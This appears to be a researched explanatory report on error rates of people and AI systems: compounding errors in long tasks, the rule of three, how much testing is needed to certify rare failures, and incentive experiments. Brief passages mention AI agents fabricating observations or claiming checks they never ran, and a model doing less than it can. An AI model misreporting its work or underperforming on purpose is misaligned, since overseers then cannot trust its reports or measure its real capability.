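# Error rates of people and trained AI systems at full effort

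## What counts as an error and what full effort means

An error rate is the number of errors a performer makes divided by the number of opportunities to make one. The performer may be a person, such as a typist or a surgeon, or a trained AI system, which is a computer program that learns its behaviour from data and practice instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Both make errors even in ideal conditions. The error rate, and whether more effort would lower it, matters most in work where one error can kill someone or undo a long job. Published rates range from one error in every few attempts to one in billions, sometimes for the same performer at the same task. Much of this variation comes from differences in what people chose to count.

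In *Humans are very reliable agents*, Alyssa Vance (2022) asked why AI had advanced quickly with text and images while self-driving cars kept missing their predicted arrival. Vance's answer was that researchers scored models on average performance, whereas a car has to match human drivers on their worst cases. The United States has about one traffic death for every 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is about one fatal decision in 10 billion.

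Engineers count such figures in *nines*. A success rate of 99.9% is three nines, or one failure in 1,000, and each additional nine means a tenth as many failures. One failure in 10 billion is therefore ten nines, or 99.99999999%. Vance wrote eleven, and the post's percentages for airline flights and military shooting also have one nine too many. The extra digit doesn't weaken the argument, because machines failed far more often than drivers. The best models misread about one in 1,000 of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test set. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had brought its text-generating models to a success rate of about 99.997%, which is still a failure rate some five orders of magnitude higher than that of drivers.

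Of the two inputs, the death rate is reliable, but the figure of 100 decisions per mile is a guess. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026), a release from the federal road safety agency, gives a rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026. The same death rate gives nine nines if drivers make 10 decisions per mile and eleven if they make 1,000. An *opportunity* should be an occasion on which the error could really have happened, and inflating the number of occasions is the easiest way to add nines. In a later comment, Vance estimated how rarely people take their own lives on impulse by treating every waking minute as a new decision, and got one in 3 billion. Steven Weiss, another commenter, objected that nobody decides such a thing minute by minute.

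### Objections to the ten nines

ArthurB commented on Vance's post that drivers make plenty of decisions per mile but far fewer than 100 that are life or death, because they can easily correct most wrong decisions with another. Driving allows a great deal of *recovery*, which means noticing and correcting an error before it does harm. In Science Serving Society's *Driver performance*, the traffic-safety researcher Leonard Evans describes driving as a closed loop in which the driver steers or brakes, sees what the car does, and adjusts.

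Drivers often make errors, whether or not they correct them. The American Automobile Association (1965), in *A report of driving errors made by 10,860 licensed drivers*, counted 143,695 errors, about one every 0.4 mile. At 100 decisions a mile, that is one wrong decision in 40, which is fewer than two nines. Researchers at Virginia Tech, in *100-car Naturalistic Driving Study tracks drivers for a year* (2005), put cameras and sensors in the cars of over 100 volunteers and recorded about 2 million miles of ordinary driving. They found 82 crashes, most of them unknown to the police, along with 761 near-crashes, which required a rapid and severe manoeuvre, and 8,295 milder incidents. For each crash, there were about 110 occasions when a driver got out of trouble. This ratio is rough, because other people surely caused some of the trouble and the count leaves out errors that required no evasion.

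Roads and cars deserve part of the credit too, as the commenter RedMan pointed out. Sports Illustrated's *Imperiled Freedom of the Open Road* (1962) gives the American death rate as 12 per 100 million miles in 1941 and 5.1 two decades later, and credits better roads, better cars and better hospital care. The fall from 12 to 1.02 is slightly more than one nine, and it is hard to believe that drivers' judgement improved twelvefold. According to TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026), 28 motorcyclists died per 100 million miles in 2024, against 0.78 car occupants. Riders may be younger or bolder than car drivers, but a good part of that 36-fold gap must be due to the lack of a steel body around the rider. Design also affects which errors people make. The commenter romeostevensit recalled tests in which drivers steered more precisely with a joystick than with a wheel but crashed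 more often, because the joystick made an extreme input too easy. There is also a selection effect, since, as the commenter Bucky remarked, tasks that people could not do reliably would not exist or would be less exacting.

The objections so far lower the drivers' score, but ArthurB made one that raises it, which is that the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. In the Virginia Tech recordings, fatigue contributed to 12% of crashes, and inattention came just before nearly 80% of them. Douglas_Knight replied that anyone replacing all drivers with robots should care about the average driver, drunks included. That is right for transport policy, but measuring what a driver can do requires looking at sober, rested drivers, and the national death rate does not separate them from the rest.

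Fatality rates also differ from MNIST accuracy in that they measure only *tail risk*, the chance of rare outcomes much worse than the average error. MNIST accuracy leaves tail risk out because every misread digit counts the same. Ivan Vendrov argued that people avoid catastrophe largely by acting cautiously when they don't understand what they see, for instance by slowing down, but MNIST scoring doesn't reward caution. He guessed that existing networks could reach six or seven nines on MNIST if they could answer "I don't know" to the most confusing 0.2% of images. Ash Gray doubted that this would carry over to harder tasks. A fair comparison needs to count the same event for people and AI systems, such as misread images or crashes, and self-driving cars now have crash records.

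Only the part of Vance's argument about benchmarks holds up. A test on which 99.9% counts as excellent cannot show whether a system is fit for work that needs 99.99999% reliability. The ten nines figure describes the combined performance of a driver, a car, a road and an ambulance service.

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Effort affects some kinds of error more than others. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason sorted errors by intention. In a *slip*, the plan is right but the person carries it out wrongly, as when a physician means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams and writes 5. In a *lapse*, the plan is right but memory or attention fails, as when a nurse gives a dose late. In a *mistake*, the person acts as planned, but the plan is wrong. A doctor who knows that an antibiotic dose needs adjusting for a patient with kidney disease but applies the wrong formula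 has made a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who doesn't adjust the dose because they never learned that kidney disease requires it has made a knowledge-based mistake.

Skilled people make slips because they perform familiar actions without attending to them, and Reason regarded absent-mindedness as the drawback of this skill. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker. A low railway bridge sheared off the top deck, and six people died. He told the inquest that it had not been in his mind that he was driving a double-decker. In about 40% of absent-minded slips, a strong habit takes over from the intention in this way. Concentrating harder doesn't always prevent them, because attention to a habitual action can disrupt it. Reason advised against thinking about one's feet while running downstairs, for example. Concentration also doesn't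 help a junior doctor who errs because he or she doesn't know a fact.

The harm an error causes is a poor guide to the error itself. Most errors have no serious consequences, and Reason held that circumstances, more than psychology, determine which ones do. Switching on the kettle instead of the toaster causes mild embarrassment, while a comparable slip by an operator at Chernobyl contributed to a reactor explosion. Engineers use separate words for the error and the harm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses "error" for a deviation in the state of a system and "failure" for a breach of what the system was supposed to deliver, so an error that is recovered before it leads to a failure still counts as an error.

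Trained systems show something like the same division between planning and doing. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models a list of words with a number attached to each, told them which words to look up, and asked for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but they still made errors as the task went on. Those errors are close to slips. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of AI agents, which are systems that let a language model take a series of actions with tools. A language model annotated the runs and attributed 42% of the failures to a wrong decision made with adequate information, which resembles a mistake, and 11% to a misread or dropped observation. Another 26% began with a fabrication, which has no obvious place in Reason's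 scheme. In these cases the agent asserted a fact it had not observed or a check it had not performed, or passed a made-up value to a tool.

Deliberate harm should be counted separately from error. The commenter gwern complained that guns look safe in Vance's figures only because murder and suicide are left out, and that passengers die just the same when a pilot flies into a mountain on purpose. Vance answered that intentional killing is less like error than like misalignment, in which an AI system has aims its makers did not want. The separation makes sense for measuring errors, though passengers have reason to ask about both accidental and deliberate crashes. The distinction is not always clear. Someone who skips a standard procedure may have forgotten it or decided to ignore it, and Reason allowed that such a departure can be both an error and a violation.

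### Full effort

Industrial psychologists distinguish *maximum performance*, what people can do, from *typical performance*, what they will do. Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli proposed in 1988 that people come close to their maximum when they know that someone is evaluating them, have accepted an instruction to do their best, and work for a short enough time to stay focused. Klehe and Anderson (2007), in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, tested this on 138 students who looked up prices in two online hardware catalogues for an hour and a half. Eight other volunteers had left because they found the work too strenuous or too boring. Under the maximum condition, the students tried harder, and their results depended more on knowledge and skill and less on differences in effort.

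For a person, full effort means having something at stake, enough time, training in the best available method, and rest. It also has to be measured over a short period, since nobody works at maximum performance for a whole career. The error rate from a brief test under scrutiny is therefore a bad forecast of the error rate in routine work. People disagree about whether to credit the method to the person. A commenter called Unnamed argued that low death rates in surgery reflect decades of better tools and procedures, not anything inherent in surgeons. JBlack replied that people who are reliable only within such a framework are still reliable. JBlack's view suits this report because surgeons can't do their best without modern techniques.

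A trained system's full effort depends on its training objective (what its makers trained it to do), the wording of the prompt, the tools it can use and the computing time it may spend before answering, rather than on rest and stakes. GPT-3, a language model that Vance used as an example, was trained to predict text, and Steven Weiss thought it meaningless to compare it with people at tasks that have a goal. Computing time can make a very large difference. In the task of Sinha and colleagues, the model DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps when it had to answer at once, while R1, its "thinking" version, which reasons at length before it answers, completed over 100. An error rate for V3 answering at once would therefore describe its performance in that setting, not the limit of what it can do. A model may also do less than it can, so its measured error rate may be higher than its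 best.

The *error floor* is the lowest error rate a performer can reach through more effort alone. Part of the floor can come from the test itself. As gwern noted, some of the remaining errors on MNIST involve digits that are hopelessly ambiguous or mislabeled, which people and machines could get right only by luck.

### Errors over many steps

Small error rates grow large over a long task. If a task has N steps, each step comes out right with probability p, and the steps are independent, then all of them come out right with probability p^N. At 99% per step, ten steps succeed about 90% of the time, and at 69 steps the chance drops just below one half. Sinha and colleagues turn the formula round to find how long a task can be before success falls to a chosen level s:

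N = ln(s) / ln(p)

A system that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has an even chance of completing about 693 steps without an error. At 99.99%, the number is about 6,930 steps, and each further nine multiplies it by ten. The same reasoning applies to people, with years in place of steps. In Evans's figures, published by Science Serving Society, the average American driver crashes once in 11.7 years and so has a slightly better than even chance of driving for eight years without a crash.

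The formula fails when the performer can recover, because a run with an error can still succeed. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without recovery, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance per step of becoming clean again, about six in ten survive, even though clean runs pick up errors at the same rate. These numbers are invented, and real recovery can be much weaker. In *ReflectPO* (2026), an agent running on the small language model Qwen3-8B later corrected only about 19% of its erroneous steps.

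Dependence between steps can raise or lower the share of tasks that succeed, even when the error rate per step stays the same. Suppose performers get 99% of all steps right on tasks of 100 steps. If the errors are independent, 37% of the tasks succeed. If the errors bunch together, so that one task in 100 goes wrong at every step and the others are flawless, 99% succeed. If every task contains exactly one error, none succeed. Real errors tend to lead to others. Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers in the record of a model's earlier work and found that its later accuracy fell, though recent models that reason before answering did not show this drop. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks for AI agents, treats independent compounding as "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

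## How much testing a claim about rare errors needs

The formulas for long tasks start from a known error rate. For a rare error, nobody knows the rate, and often the only evidence is a test in which nothing went wrong. Such a test can rule out high rates, but it can't show that the rate is zero.

### The rule of three

Let p now be the chance of failure on each trial. By the formula for long tasks, n independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, testers reject any value of p that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest value they cannot reject solves

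(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, the 95% upper bound on the error rate after n trials without an error is about 3/n. The bound is about one in 100 after 300 error-free trials, one in 1,000 after 3,000, and one in 10,000 after 30,000. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in a billion hours takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years on a single machine.

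The 95% is the chance that the test will expose an error rate of one in 10,000, not the chance that a performer who passes has a lower rate. A performer with exactly that rate will still get through 30,000 trials without an error one time in 20. A tester who repeats the whole test until it comes out clean will therefore need 20 attempts on average, even if the performer never improves.

If one failure occurs, the equation must use the chance of seeing at most one failure, and the bound becomes about 4.7/n. One failure in 30,000 trials therefore raises the bound from one in 10,000 to about one in 6,300. Getting back to one in 10,000 takes about 17,400 more trials without a second failure. The earlier trials count only if the system is left unchanged, because a repaired system is a different program. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based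 Systems*, pointed out that a repair can introduce a new fault of any size, so only another long run can show that it did no harm.

### Very low failure rates

In 1993 two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, did this kind of arithmetic for flight computers in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They assumed that a program fails with the same small probability on every input. If it is allowed to fail on only one 10-hour flight in a billion, its mean time to failure has to be about 10 billion hours. A single copy would take 1.14 million years on average to show its first failure. Testing ten copies at once would take 114,000 years and testing 10,000 would take 114 years, but testers can rarely afford more than ten.

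Butler and Finelli's estimates suggest that developers can't avoid long tests by extrapolating from shorter ones. They took data from an experiment in which removing successive bugs cut one program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the failure rates and extended it to the rate that a flight computer would need, about three failures in a million billion inputs. By this extrapolation, 23 bugs would have to be removed, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. The estimates for five other programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Even these estimates rely on the line staying straight far beyond the data.

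Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in the test records of a command and control system. When the program had failed 40 times, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early and get fixed, which leaves those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

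The obstacle to testing is the number of opportunities for error, which is small for some systems. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, 1.3 years of testing would be enough. This doesn't help with flight controls, which take ten or more inputs a second. Computers have become much faster since then, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that very long simulated tests had become feasible. They added that the remaining doubt is then about the simulator and the *oracle*, the procedure that decides whether each output is right. An oracle that misses one wrong output in ten is tolerable, but if it passes a whole class of wrong outputs, a test of any length can finish without detecting an error. Wrong answer keys cause a similar problem in AI benchmarks.

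### Miles for a self-driving fleet

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that their death rate is no higher than the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

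A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance and would pass this test only 5% of the time. A fleet twice as safe would pass about 22% of the time. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive in a comparison that allows deaths. If self-driving cars are 20% safer than human drivers, they need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing any improvement with 95% confidence. That would take the same hundred cars 518 years. If they are only 5% safer, they need 215 billion miles. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles and about 96 deaths.

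Robotaxi fleets passed a hundred cars long ago, so the estimates in years are out of date. The mileage estimates still apply, though they are slightly higher at NHTSA's latest rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, which raises the first figure to 294 million. The calculation also treats the human death rate as exactly known and fixed. That rate fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a fleet on a long test might beat a benchmark that no longer applies.

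Testing a claim about more common events takes far less driving. Human drivers have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, and 1.6 million crash-free miles would be enough to show that a machine matches that rate. Showing a 20% improvement would take 65 million miles. Crash records of this kind now exist, but inferring a death rate from them means assuming that people and machines have the same ratio of deaths to crashes. A machine might well avoid most minor crashes and still make an occasional error at high speed that a person would not.

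### What prior evidence adds

Engineers know a good deal about a flight computer before they test it, including how its makers worked and how their earlier designs performed. The rule of three leaves out this knowledge. Bayesian statistics includes it as a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, which engineers then update with the test results.

Littlewood and Strigini began with an observer who finds every failure rate equally credible. After any number of clean hours, this observer should give even odds that the program will run for the same number again. A thousand clean hours therefore make another thousand an even bet, but give only a 0.1% chance of a million. They then described an observer with real prior beliefs by two numbers, a and b, which act like a count of a failures in b hours of earlier testing. After t0 clean hours, the chance of surviving another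 t hours is

((b + t0) / (b + t0 + t))^a

If this observer starts with a = 0.11 and b = 837, the formula gives the program an even chance of running for a million hours after a thousand hours without a failure. But the observer already gave it a 45.8% chance before the test. Starting with a = 0.5 and b = 332,333 leads to the same result, and the chance beforehand was 49.9%. So after the same test one person arrives at 0.1% and another at 50%, and the 500-fold difference comes entirely from what they believed before it.

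The prior also needs evidence, and a maker's track record supplies little. If a company's last ten products all met their target, someone who started with no opinion about the company should give the next one an 11 in 12 chance of meeting its target, or (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes in n attempts. The remaining 1 in 12 chance of a miss is too large to support a claim about error rates measured in billionths. Knowing that the earlier ten products met such a low target would also require an enormous service record.

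A more promising idea, which Littlewood and Strigini favoured in 2011, is to treat careful design and proof as evidence that a program has no faults. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a program is free of dangerous faults, and thinks a faulty version would fail once in 1,000 hours. After 5,000 hours without a failure, the assessor's doubt falls from 10% to less than 0.1%. If a faulty version would fail only once in a million hours, the same test leaves the doubt at almost exactly 10%, and the program's expected failure rate is then one in 10 million hours. To get that rate down to one in a billion hours, the assessor would have to be 99.9% sure that the program is free of dangerous faults, and 5,000 hours of testing can't make them that sure.

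The Bayesian reply is right that evidence other than a test counts. But when failures are very rare, nearly all of the confidence has to come from that other evidence, and people who claim that failures are this rare should be able to say what it is.

### When a clean test misleads

Even a long enough test can give a false bound, because the rule of three assumes that the trials are independent. For example, 30,000 trials might be 300 tasks that a system attempted 100 times each. If the system always passes a task that it has passed once, the repeats add no information, and the bound is one in 100 instead of one in 10,000. Conventional software often behaves like this. Butler and Finelli explain that a program is either right or wrong for a given input and internal state, and that the randomness comes from the order in which inputs arrive. Many AI systems vary from run to run, so their effective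 number of trials is between 300 and 30,000. Tests of people have a milder form of the same problem. Thirty thousand keystrokes by one rested typist are weak evidence about other typists, or about the same typist when tired.

The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for the next. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Bishop concluded from RAND's graph that a hundred cars could settle the question of crash rates by driving 10,000 miles each. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, replied that this holds only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as human driving, so a million miles in sunny suburbs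 would not be enough.

A test can match real use perfectly and still hide a dangerous weakness in its average. Take a program that reads medicine labels, one in 1,000 of which is handwritten. It misreads one printed label in a million and one handwritten label in 20:

0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.05 ≈ 0.000051

The program averages about one error in 20,000 labels. A random sample of 30,000 labels will contain about 30 handwritten ones, and the program has a one-in-five chance of reading the whole sample correctly. If it does, the tester could correctly claim fewer than one error in 10,000. But a pharmacy that sends the program only handwritten labels would get about one error in every 20. The 30 handwritten labels in the sample show only that the error rate for that kind of label is below about one in 10, so handwritten labels need to be tested separately and in much larger numbers.

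The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), does not allow this kind of averaging. A failure that can occur only in certain phases of flight, such as landing, has to meet the target for those phases, and the manufacturer may not average the risk over hours of cruising. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) similarly leaves safety violations out of its overall score for AI agents, because an agent that is safe 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have a good average.

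### Targets that no test can reach

The FAA guidance sets a maximum rate for each failure according to how much harm it would do. Industrial standards instead use *safety integrity levels* (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* lists their separate limits for equipment that works continuously and for equipment that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown. The last column of the table applies the rule of three to each limit.

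| Type of failure | Highest acceptable rate | Clean testing for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, major (significantly reduced safety margins) | 1 in 100,000 flight hours | 300,000 hours (34 years) |
| Aircraft, hazardous (for example, serious or fatal injuries to a few people) | 1 in 10 million flight hours | 30 million hours (3,400 years) |
| Aircraft, catastrophic (multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft) | 1 in a billion flight hours | 3 billion hours (342,000 years) |
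| SIL 4, continuous use | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million hours (34,000 years) |
| SIL 4, on demand | 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. They wanted all catastrophic system failures together to stay below one in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal allowance of one failure per billion hours. Rabanser and colleagues cite the figure to AI developers as a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, but it covers only a single kind of failure. The allowance for all of an aircraft's systems together was a hundred times looser. Even so, one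 in a billion isn't too strict. Littlewood and Strigini note that it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Manufacturers support the figure mainly by designing systems so that no single failure is catastrophic, then multiplying the failure rates of independent parts. With narrow exceptions, the FAA does not allow any single failure, however improbable, to cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophe requires at least two failures together. If two independent units each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. A manufacturer can show the rate for one unit by running 100 of them for 3,000 hours each, or about four months.

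All of this depends on the failures being independent. If a manufacturer cannot show that failures are independent, the FAA treats them as one failure, and it expects a search for common causes such as fire, loss of power and shared design errors. Butler and Finelli gave an example in which three versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours. An engineer who assumes independence calculates that two of them will fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. If they really fail together once in 10 million hours, the engineer's figure is too low by a factor of more than 300, yet a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure.

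There is usually no number for errors in the design itself. The FAA accepts that nobody can test a complex system exhaustively and asks for *development assurance*, which means planned work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and code, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini recalled having once paraphrased this position as saying that, since nobody can prove the required rate, "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". Similarly, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at SIL 4 while acknowledging that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

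The calculation also leaves out pilots' errors. The FAA does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to them. The analysis assumes that the crew will respond correctly to a warning if they can recognise it and respond without an excessive workload. The one-in-a-billion target therefore applies to equipment and does not measure how reliably people and aircraft work together.

Ladkin (2005) recommended giving up claims of ultra-low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini preferred to design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need such a low rate. British nuclear guidance took this approach. It capped the reliability claimed for safety-critical software at one failure in 10,000 demands, which can be tested with 30,000 realistic simulated demands, and left the rest to separate safety mechanisms. But by 2011, Littlewood and Strigini reported,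 the protection system of a proposed British reactor was required to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for the Sizewell B plant 20 years earlier.

The best evidence that the aviation method works is its record in service, which is why the FAA has kept Concorde's numbers. But that evidence is available only after the public has been flying for years, and a good record can end suddenly. For example, Bell's telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

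## Experiments and contests in which people have much at stake

Many of the errors people make while trying hard are common enough to count, though no test of feasible length can measure an error that happens once in a billion hours. Economists have paid people large sums for right answers, and chess tournaments and professional sports have records of nearly every attempt. The people involved all have a strong reason to succeed, but they differ in how much time, practice and knowledge of a good method they have, and their error rates vary enormously.

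### A month's income for a right answer

Some economists suspect that people get psychologists' puzzles wrong because nothing depends on the answer. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 1,236 students in Nairobi. Each student answered two questions for a flat fee and then two of a different kind for a possible bonus. In some sessions the bonus was 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30), a normal payment for such experiments. In others it was 13,000 shillings, more than the median student's monthly income. The students had up to 100 minutes to finish the experiment, and nobody used all of it.

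One question was how likely a woman with a positive breast cancer scan is to have the disease. Among women screened at age 40, 1% have cancer, and the scan is positive for 80% of them and 9.6% of the others. Out of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer and 80 of them test positive, but so do about 950 of the 9,900 without cancer. The answer is 80 out of 1,030, or 7.8%. People usually give a much higher figure because they overlook how rare the disease is, an error known as *base-rate neglect*. An easier version gave the same information as numbers of women instead of percentages, with a diagram.

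In the *Wason selection task*, students saw four cards showing 3, 8, green and brown. They had to turn over only the cards that could reveal whether every even-numbered card was green on the other side. The right choice is 8 and brown. A common error is to turn over the green card, which can't break the rule whatever is on its back. In a second version with the same logic, students had to choose which customers to check in a bar where people must be at least 18 to drink alcohol.

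The *cognitive reflection test* uses questions with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but many people answer 10. The table gives the results for the five tasks that Enke and colleagues scored as right or wrong.

| Task | Extra time taken with the large bonus | Error rate, small bonus | Error rate, large bonus |
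|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection | 35% | 62% | 52% |
| Base rates, given as percentages | 47% | 89% | 92% |
| Base rates, given as numbers of people | 52% | 75% | 68% |
| Cards with numbers and colours | 30% | 81% | 86% |
| Cards with drinks and ages | 28% | 41% | 38% |

A sixth task measured *anchoring*, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. Raising the irrelevant number by ten raised the students' estimates by about five, whichever bonus they were offered. Across all six tasks, the large bonus made students take 39% longer, but only the improvement on the reflection test was statistically significant. Even with a month's income at stake, error rates stayed between roughly 40% and 90%. The experiment was large enough to rule out gains of more than 3 or 4 percentage points on the two abstract tasks, but not gains of 14 points on the cards with drinks or 18 points on the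 easier base-rate questions. The evidence that money doesn't help is therefore much stronger for the hardest problems.

Enke and colleagues think the students mostly lacked a method, not motivation. An extra minute on a question was associated with only about one more percentage point of right answers. The reflection test was an exception, probably because anyone who pauses over the tempting answer can check it by adding the prices. A ball at 10 shillings and a bat at 110 come to 120. Students can check an answer to the screening question only if they know how to work it out. The two versions of the card task also support this reading. About 14% of students solved it with numbers and colours and 57% with drinks and ages, a far larger difference than any bonus made.

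Another possible explanation is that the students stopped thinking too soon because they were sure of their answers. On the card and reflection tasks, they rated their confidence at 6.2 out of 7 on average, although they were often wrong, and the large bonus increased the time they spent by only 72 seconds per question. Some might have found the right method if they had doubted their answers.

Either way, these error rates don't describe full effort, which includes using the best available method. Someone who had learned the screening calculation could probably get it right without being paid. Enke and colleagues also chose puzzles that people were known to fail, and each student saw only two questions of a kind, whereas a typist or a surgeon has repeated the same actions thousands of times and seen the results. The experiment is a better guide to how such people handle an unfamiliar problem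 when they don't realise that their usual way of thinking won't work.

Enke and colleagues asked 68 researchers and Harvard students to forecast the results. The forecasters expected money to matter more than it did. On average, they predicted that the small bonus would improve performance by about 25% and the large one by another 25%.

### Rewards that made performance worse

A large reward can even make people perform worse. *Performance under pressure and its impact on compensation* (2025), a study of professional basketball, describes *choking* as performing worse under stress despite having the skills for the task. The best-known experiments on choking with money at stake are in *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes*, a 2005 working paper by Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues, later published as a journal article. The researchers offered 87 residents of a rural Indian town up to 4, 40 or 400 rupees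 for each of six games, when average spending per person in rural India was 495 rupees a month.

The games included steering a ball past holes in a tilting board and fitting nine metal quarter-circles into a frame. Players reached the top performance level in 26% of games when playing for 4 rupees, 22% when playing for 40, and 6% when playing for 400. In the game with the metal pieces, 25% of those playing for 4 rupees and 33% of those playing for 40 finished fast enough for full payment, but nobody playing for 400 did.

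Counting how many people reach a pass mark can exaggerate how much large rewards raise error rates. In one game, players had 14 chances to recall the last three digits of a sequence. They averaged 4.9 correct answers for the smallest reward and 4.6 for the largest, so the error rate rose only from 65% to 67%. But the share who reached the top level, which took six correct answers, fell from 43% to 21%. In a game of throwing balls at a target, the largest reward made no significant difference.

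Ariely and colleagues then offered 24 students at MIT up to $30 or up to $300 for each of two four-minute tasks. For the larger reward, the students pressed two keys in alternation more often, but they did worse at finding the two numbers in a grid of 12 that add up to 10. In a third experiment, 39 students in Chicago failed to solve 61% of anagrams when working alone and 78% when working in front of the group. The pay per anagram was the same in both settings, so an audience can worsen performance without any extra money.

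Later work casts doubt on how general the money effect is. In *The roles of selection and practice in mitigating negative responses to high-powered incentives*, Macera (2025) gave the number-finding task to 293 students in Chile, with one payment ten times the other. Students who didn't know the task in advance solved 6% fewer grids for the higher payment, a drop that could be due to chance. Students randomly selected to be allowed up to 20 minutes of practice beforehand solved 9% more grids for the higher payment. Those who had answered an advertisement for people who add quickly solved 12% more.

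Macera also found that 50% of the unpractised students did worse when the payment was higher and 40% did better. Some of that spread must be luck, because few people get the same score twice in a four-minute test. The evidence for the effect of practice is stronger, because students were randomly assigned to practise. However, the task had no penalty for wrong answers, so the experiment shows that practised students solved more problems under high stakes but doesn't show whether they made fewer errors per attempt.

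Ariely and colleagues review several explanations for choking. Pressure may make people attend to movements they normally make automatically, the same hazard Reason saw in thinking about one's feet on the stairs. A large reward may also narrow people's attention too far or distract them. Choking doesn't seem to require human worries about money or reputation. In *Monkeys exhibit a paradoxical decrease in performance in high-stakes scenarios*, three rhesus monkeys trained on a difficult reaching task did worse when the possible reward was exceptionally large.

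The highest stakes don't always give the lowest error rate, especially for beginners. A test of what a person can do should measure performance after practice, at several levels of reward, and use the best result.

### Chess endgames with known answers

Chess tournaments test people who have practised for most of their lives and care a great deal about winning, but it is hard to know which moves are errors. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, solved this by looking only at positions with six or fewer pieces, for which *tablebases* list the result of perfect play. Programmers build a tablebase by starting with positions where the game is over and working backwards through the positions that lead to them, until every position is marked as a win for White, a win for Black or a draw.

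A move counts as a blunder if it turns a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn one into a loss. Anderson and colleagues left out positions that were already lost, since no move could make those worse. That left 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on an internet chess server and 880,000 by elite players in international tournaments. For the amateurs, they concentrated on games in which each player had three minutes in total.

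To measure difficulty, they calculated the share of legal moves in a position that are blunders. This is the error rate of someone who moves at random. Actual blunder rates followed a simple formula quite closely. Suppose a player is c times as likely to choose any particular good move as any particular blunder, and let β be the share of moves that are blunders. Then

blunder rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

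The best fit was c = 15 for the amateurs and c = 100 for the elite. The formula gives these approximate rates:

| Share of legal moves that are blunders | Amateur blunder rate | Elite blunder rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 37.5% | 8.3% |

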